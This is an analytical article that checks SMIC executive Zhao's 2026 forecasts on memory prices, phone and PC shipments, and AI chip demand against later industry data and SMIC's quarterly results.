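Memory prices kept rising in the third quarter, but more slowly. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) put memory costs about 350% higher than a year earlier. They had risen by 50% to 100% in each of the preceding quarters, but rose by only a low double-digit percentage in the third. The full year in Zhao's forecast ends in February 2027, but TrendForce expects general-purpose DRAM prices to rise another 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027.

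Zhao was right that memory supply would grow. 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reports that memory manufacturers were expanding capacity and shipping more. But they kept shifting production toward server memory, which was more lucrative. 蘇 reports that phone makers therefore still had tight allocations even as they built fewer phones. Cloud companies could buy the ordinary DRAM that Zhao had expected to go to phone makers.

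His timetable was also too short. He based it on equipment deliveries, most of which took four to eight months, and assumed that production would then increase quickly. In August, he told analysts that SMIC typically needs about 16 months to build a line, introduce a product and get the customer's approval, according to Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Trans): Price hikes lift GPM, depreciation still a drag* (2026). Consumer memory may need less time, but nine months left little room for delay.

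Equipment deliveries slowed after February, when Zhao put the longest waits at 12 to 16 months. By November, some of SMIC's orders were taking more than 24 months, according to the Reuters report *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Che and Baptista, 2026). Export controls may make SMIC wait longer than foreign memory makers, so its delays are only rough evidence about the industry.

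The forecast about distributors depended on the one about supply. A distributor that expects higher prices has no reason to sell early, and contract prices had not peaked by December. Spot prices slipped in late November, but too little to show that distributors were selling their memory on the scale Zhao had expected.

### Phone and PC sales fell when he expected a recovery

The decline in phone shipments got much worse in the third quarter, when Zhao had hoped for a recovery. The research firm Omdia estimates that shipments fell 20% from a year earlier, after a 6% fall in the second quarter (Semiconductor Today, *Smartphone shipments shrink 20% in Q3/2026 as memory crisis reshapes competition*). Counterpoint also estimates a 20% fall (Rojas, 2026, *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low*). IDC estimates a 22% fall to 255.3 million, the steepest it has recorded.

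PC shipments fell 20.1% to 62.7 million, after a 3.8% fall in the second quarter, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). Phone and PC shipments together fell by about 88 million from a year earlier, based on IDC's figures.

Makers of cheaper phones did worst. Omdia's figures in Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3* show that Apple's shipments held steady and Samsung's fell 5%, while Xiaomi's fell 29% and OPPO's fell 39%. IDC says Chinese brands were particularly exposed because they sell many low-end phones. SMIC depends heavily on Chinese customers.

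The two transcripts of the February call differ on what Zhao said about total output. In Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Trans): Street Too Bearish on Smartphones* (2026), he says annual phone and PC output should stay broadly stable, which the third-quarter figures contradict. In the 業績會第一現場 transcript, he says total output of electronic devices should be more or less unchanged "by the end of next year", no matter how many fewer phones companies make in 2026. He may have meant that higher output in 2027 would make up for the production lost in 2026.

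If phone shipments fall 16.7% in 2026, as IDC forecast in August, they would have to grow 20% in 2027 to return to the 2025 level, and 40% for the two-year total to match two years at that level. IDC expects no recovery before 2028, so Zhao's forecast will probably fail on either reading.

Zhao assumed that the shortage would only delay purchases of phones and computers. But IDC reports that many people are keeping their old devices longer because new ones cost more. They may still buy a phone in 2028, but that would be too late to help a company that built up stock for the third quarter of 2026.

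PC makers and sellers had also pulled demand forward by buying heavily early in the year to get ahead of price rises. This left little demand for the third quarter, and sellers began to worry that they had too much stock.

Zhao had advised SMIC's customers to build up stock for a third-quarter rebound. By August, he was telling analysts that phone companies were still using up chips they had bought earlier. Yet some customers had begun stocking up again because they feared shortages and higher prices in 2027. If those chips become hard to get, Zhao's advice may turn out better than his forecast.

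### SMIC's results in 2026

SMIC's revenue was roughly flat in the first quarter, as it had forecast, and then rose by 20% in the second despite the weak phone market.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.505 billion | $3.006 billion | $3.190 billion |
| Gross margin | 20.1% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Factory utilization | 93.1% | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Share of revenue from China | 89% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

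SMIC expected revenue to grow another 4% to 6% in the fourth quarter, which would bring the year's total to about $12.05 billion. IT之家 reported that Zhao put the total at more than $12 billion, up nearly 30%. Reuters printed $1.2 billion, which must be a mistake because SMIC took in more than twice that in every quarter. *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026) reports that the brokerage Caitong Securities expected $12.3 billion, slightly more than SMIC.

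SMIC's third-quarter revenue was 33.9% higher than a year earlier. Revenue at Hua Hong, China's other leading foundry, rose 19.9%, according to 第一财经's *AI拉动中芯、华虹业绩，四季度量价齐升趋势有望延续* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because Hua Hong's total includes a newly acquired chipmaker, and one rival can't stand in for the average of SMIC's peers. But with a lead this large, Zhao's forecast looks likely to come true.

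SMIC's utilization was 97.3% in the third quarter, above the 95% to 96% that Zhao considers a full load. SMIC reached that level by slowing engineering work to make room for urgent orders. It planned to do more engineering work in the fourth quarter, so it expected utilization to dip.

Phone chips fell from 21.5% of SMIC's wafer revenue to 14.3% in a year, partly because the rest of the business grew. 凤凰网财经's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026) calculates that phone revenue itself fell by only about 10%, to roughly $440 million. Revenue from industrial and automotive chips more than doubled, to about $590 million. Some of that growth came from AI, since SMIC has long counted some of the chips that support AI processors as industrial products.

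SMIC's revenue from computer and tablet chips rose by about 60%, even though the PC market was shrinking. Zhao attributed the recent growth in this category partly to customers moving production to China. SMIC's sales are therefore a poor guide to how many devices people are buying.

Zhao was too cautious about profits. In February, he warned that rising depreciation would weigh on SMIC's gross margin, which had been 21% in 2025. Depreciation rose by about 30%, but higher prices and fuller factories more than offset it, and by November he expected a margin of about 26% for the year.

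SMIC was further behind on its expansion. By the end of September, it had added monthly capacity for about 26,000 12-inch wafers, out of 40,000 planned for 2026, and had spent about $4.5 billion of a planned $8 billion. Zhao still expected to complete the year's expansion, but said late equipment might affect spending.

The amount that customers and others owed SMIC also rose 52% in the third quarter, while revenue rose only 6%. Large deliveries late in the quarter could explain this, but so could customers taking chips before they were able to sell them.

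### May and August: more orders than SMIC expected

On the May call, Zhao said overseas customers were moving orders to China because foreign foundries had switched more of their factories to AI and memory products. The Standard quoted him as saying Chinese factories were among the few with available capacity. SMIC's accounts show little sign of this shift so far. Its revenue from outside China was about $293 million in the third quarter, slightly more than in the first but 11% less than a year earlier. New customers may need more than a year to approve SMIC's chips, so revenue from these orders could appear later.

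Zhao also said in May that AI could further reduce the foundry capacity available for other products in 2027, and he called this a long-term trend. In February he had expected AI to take memory from phones and computers only temporarily, but that forecast proved wrong because AI was competing for space in memory factories too.

By August, customers' orders were far ahead of their earlier plans. SMIC's revenue from chips that support AI processors grew about 40% in the second quarter, according to Nikkei Asia's *China’s SMIC says AI “spillover effects” boosting peripheral chip prices*. Zhao gave the example of a server with 72 AI processors that needs 16,000 power-related chips, or more than 200 per processor. TrendForce's *China’s Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) reports that customers had already booked SMIC's BCD power chips through the end of 2027, and that SMIC was considering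 adding machines to existing factories.

SMIC had been raising prices for its scarcest products since February and March. It did not raise prices for phone chips, because the customers buying them were struggling. Zhao saw no chance that SMIC's prices would fall in 2026.

Some of these orders may be larger than customers really need, as Zhao had said of memory orders in February. A customer that needs power chips in 2027 has good reason to book capacity at both SMIC and Hua Hong. Higher revenue shows that SMIC's customers bought more chips, but not how many of those chips had gone into working servers.

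In Dolphin Research's August transcript, Zhao also comes close to answering the February headlines, saying that data centers and AI processors coming online "will not be idle". He was explaining why demand for power chips would last, so he may only have meant that owners would install and run the equipment they bought. The transcript is condensed and contains several incorrect years, so his exact wording is uncertain.

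### November: "still in its early stages"

Asked on November 13 whether AI was forming a bubble, Zhao replied that the industry was still in its early stages and demand was strong, Che and Baptista reported. Many customers that needed computing power still could not get enough. He expected the supply chain for AI chips to stay tight through 2027 because of demand from data centers and companies' private clouds.

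Chinese reports are more specific about what will be scarce. Zhang reports that Zhao said capacity would be very tight in 2027 and would probably stay tight until the middle or second half of 2028. Zhao presented this as the industry's consensus. He thought that after mid-2028, AI memory supply and demand might roughly balance, while computing power and the chips that support it might still be short. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) gives the same account.

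### SMIC's interest in what Zhao said

Zhao's forecast of a third-quarter recovery was wrong. It was also the forecast SMIC had the most to gain from, because it gave phone and computer makers a reason to keep ordering. Zhao may well have believed it, but customers should have given it less weight because it came from a supplier encouraging them to buy more.

Zhao's forecast about AI memory also served the interests of SMIC, which makes specialized memory and was raising its price. This is a weaker reason to doubt him because TrendForce and the large memory makers also expect a long shortage. His doubts about the uses of data centers brought SMIC no obvious benefit.

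The later statements were more convenient for SMIC. The May account of overseas customers moving to China made SMIC look attractive to investors and other customers. Zhao's August and November warnings of scarce capacity encouraged customers to order early and accept higher prices, and helped justify SMIC's expansion.

The fall in SMIC's share price gave Zhao another reason to reject talk of a bubble. By the day before the November call, the company's Shanghai shares had fallen about 35% since July 9, and its Hong Kong shares about 46% since June 30. His answer therefore deserves less weight than the sales figures SMIC published with it.

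He was more credible when he gave bad news on the same call, because it would not help SMIC sell chips or shares. He said demand for phones and cheaper consumer products was weak and might keep falling. SMIC also expected its gross margin to drop to between 26% and 28% in the fourth quarter.

### Does November contradict February?

Zhao's November statements do not directly contradict what he said in February. He had already called computing power insufficient in the same February answer as the data center remark. Companies can be short of computing power in 2026 and still build too much for 2029. The future uses of an industry in its early stages are also hard to predict.

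The timing is harder to reconcile. If companies built ten years' worth of data centers in two, they would finish around the start of 2028. But Zhao now thinks computing power may still be short after the middle of that year, which would mean the new data centers were heavily used soon after they opened.

The likely explanation is either that builders fell behind schedule because they could not get enough equipment or electricity, or that demand grew faster than Zhao assumed when he spoke of ten years' worth of data centers. He told analysts in August that customers' AI demand had risen materially since February, and SMIC was revising its own expansion plans as a result. So he probably raised his estimate of demand, at least for the next two years.

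But Zhao was still judging demand mainly by orders, and 90.8% of SMIC's revenue came from China. China's idle local data centers show that a shortage among his customers does not rule out waste elsewhere. He named data centers and private clouds as the sources of demand through 2027, but that does not show what they will use the computing power for.
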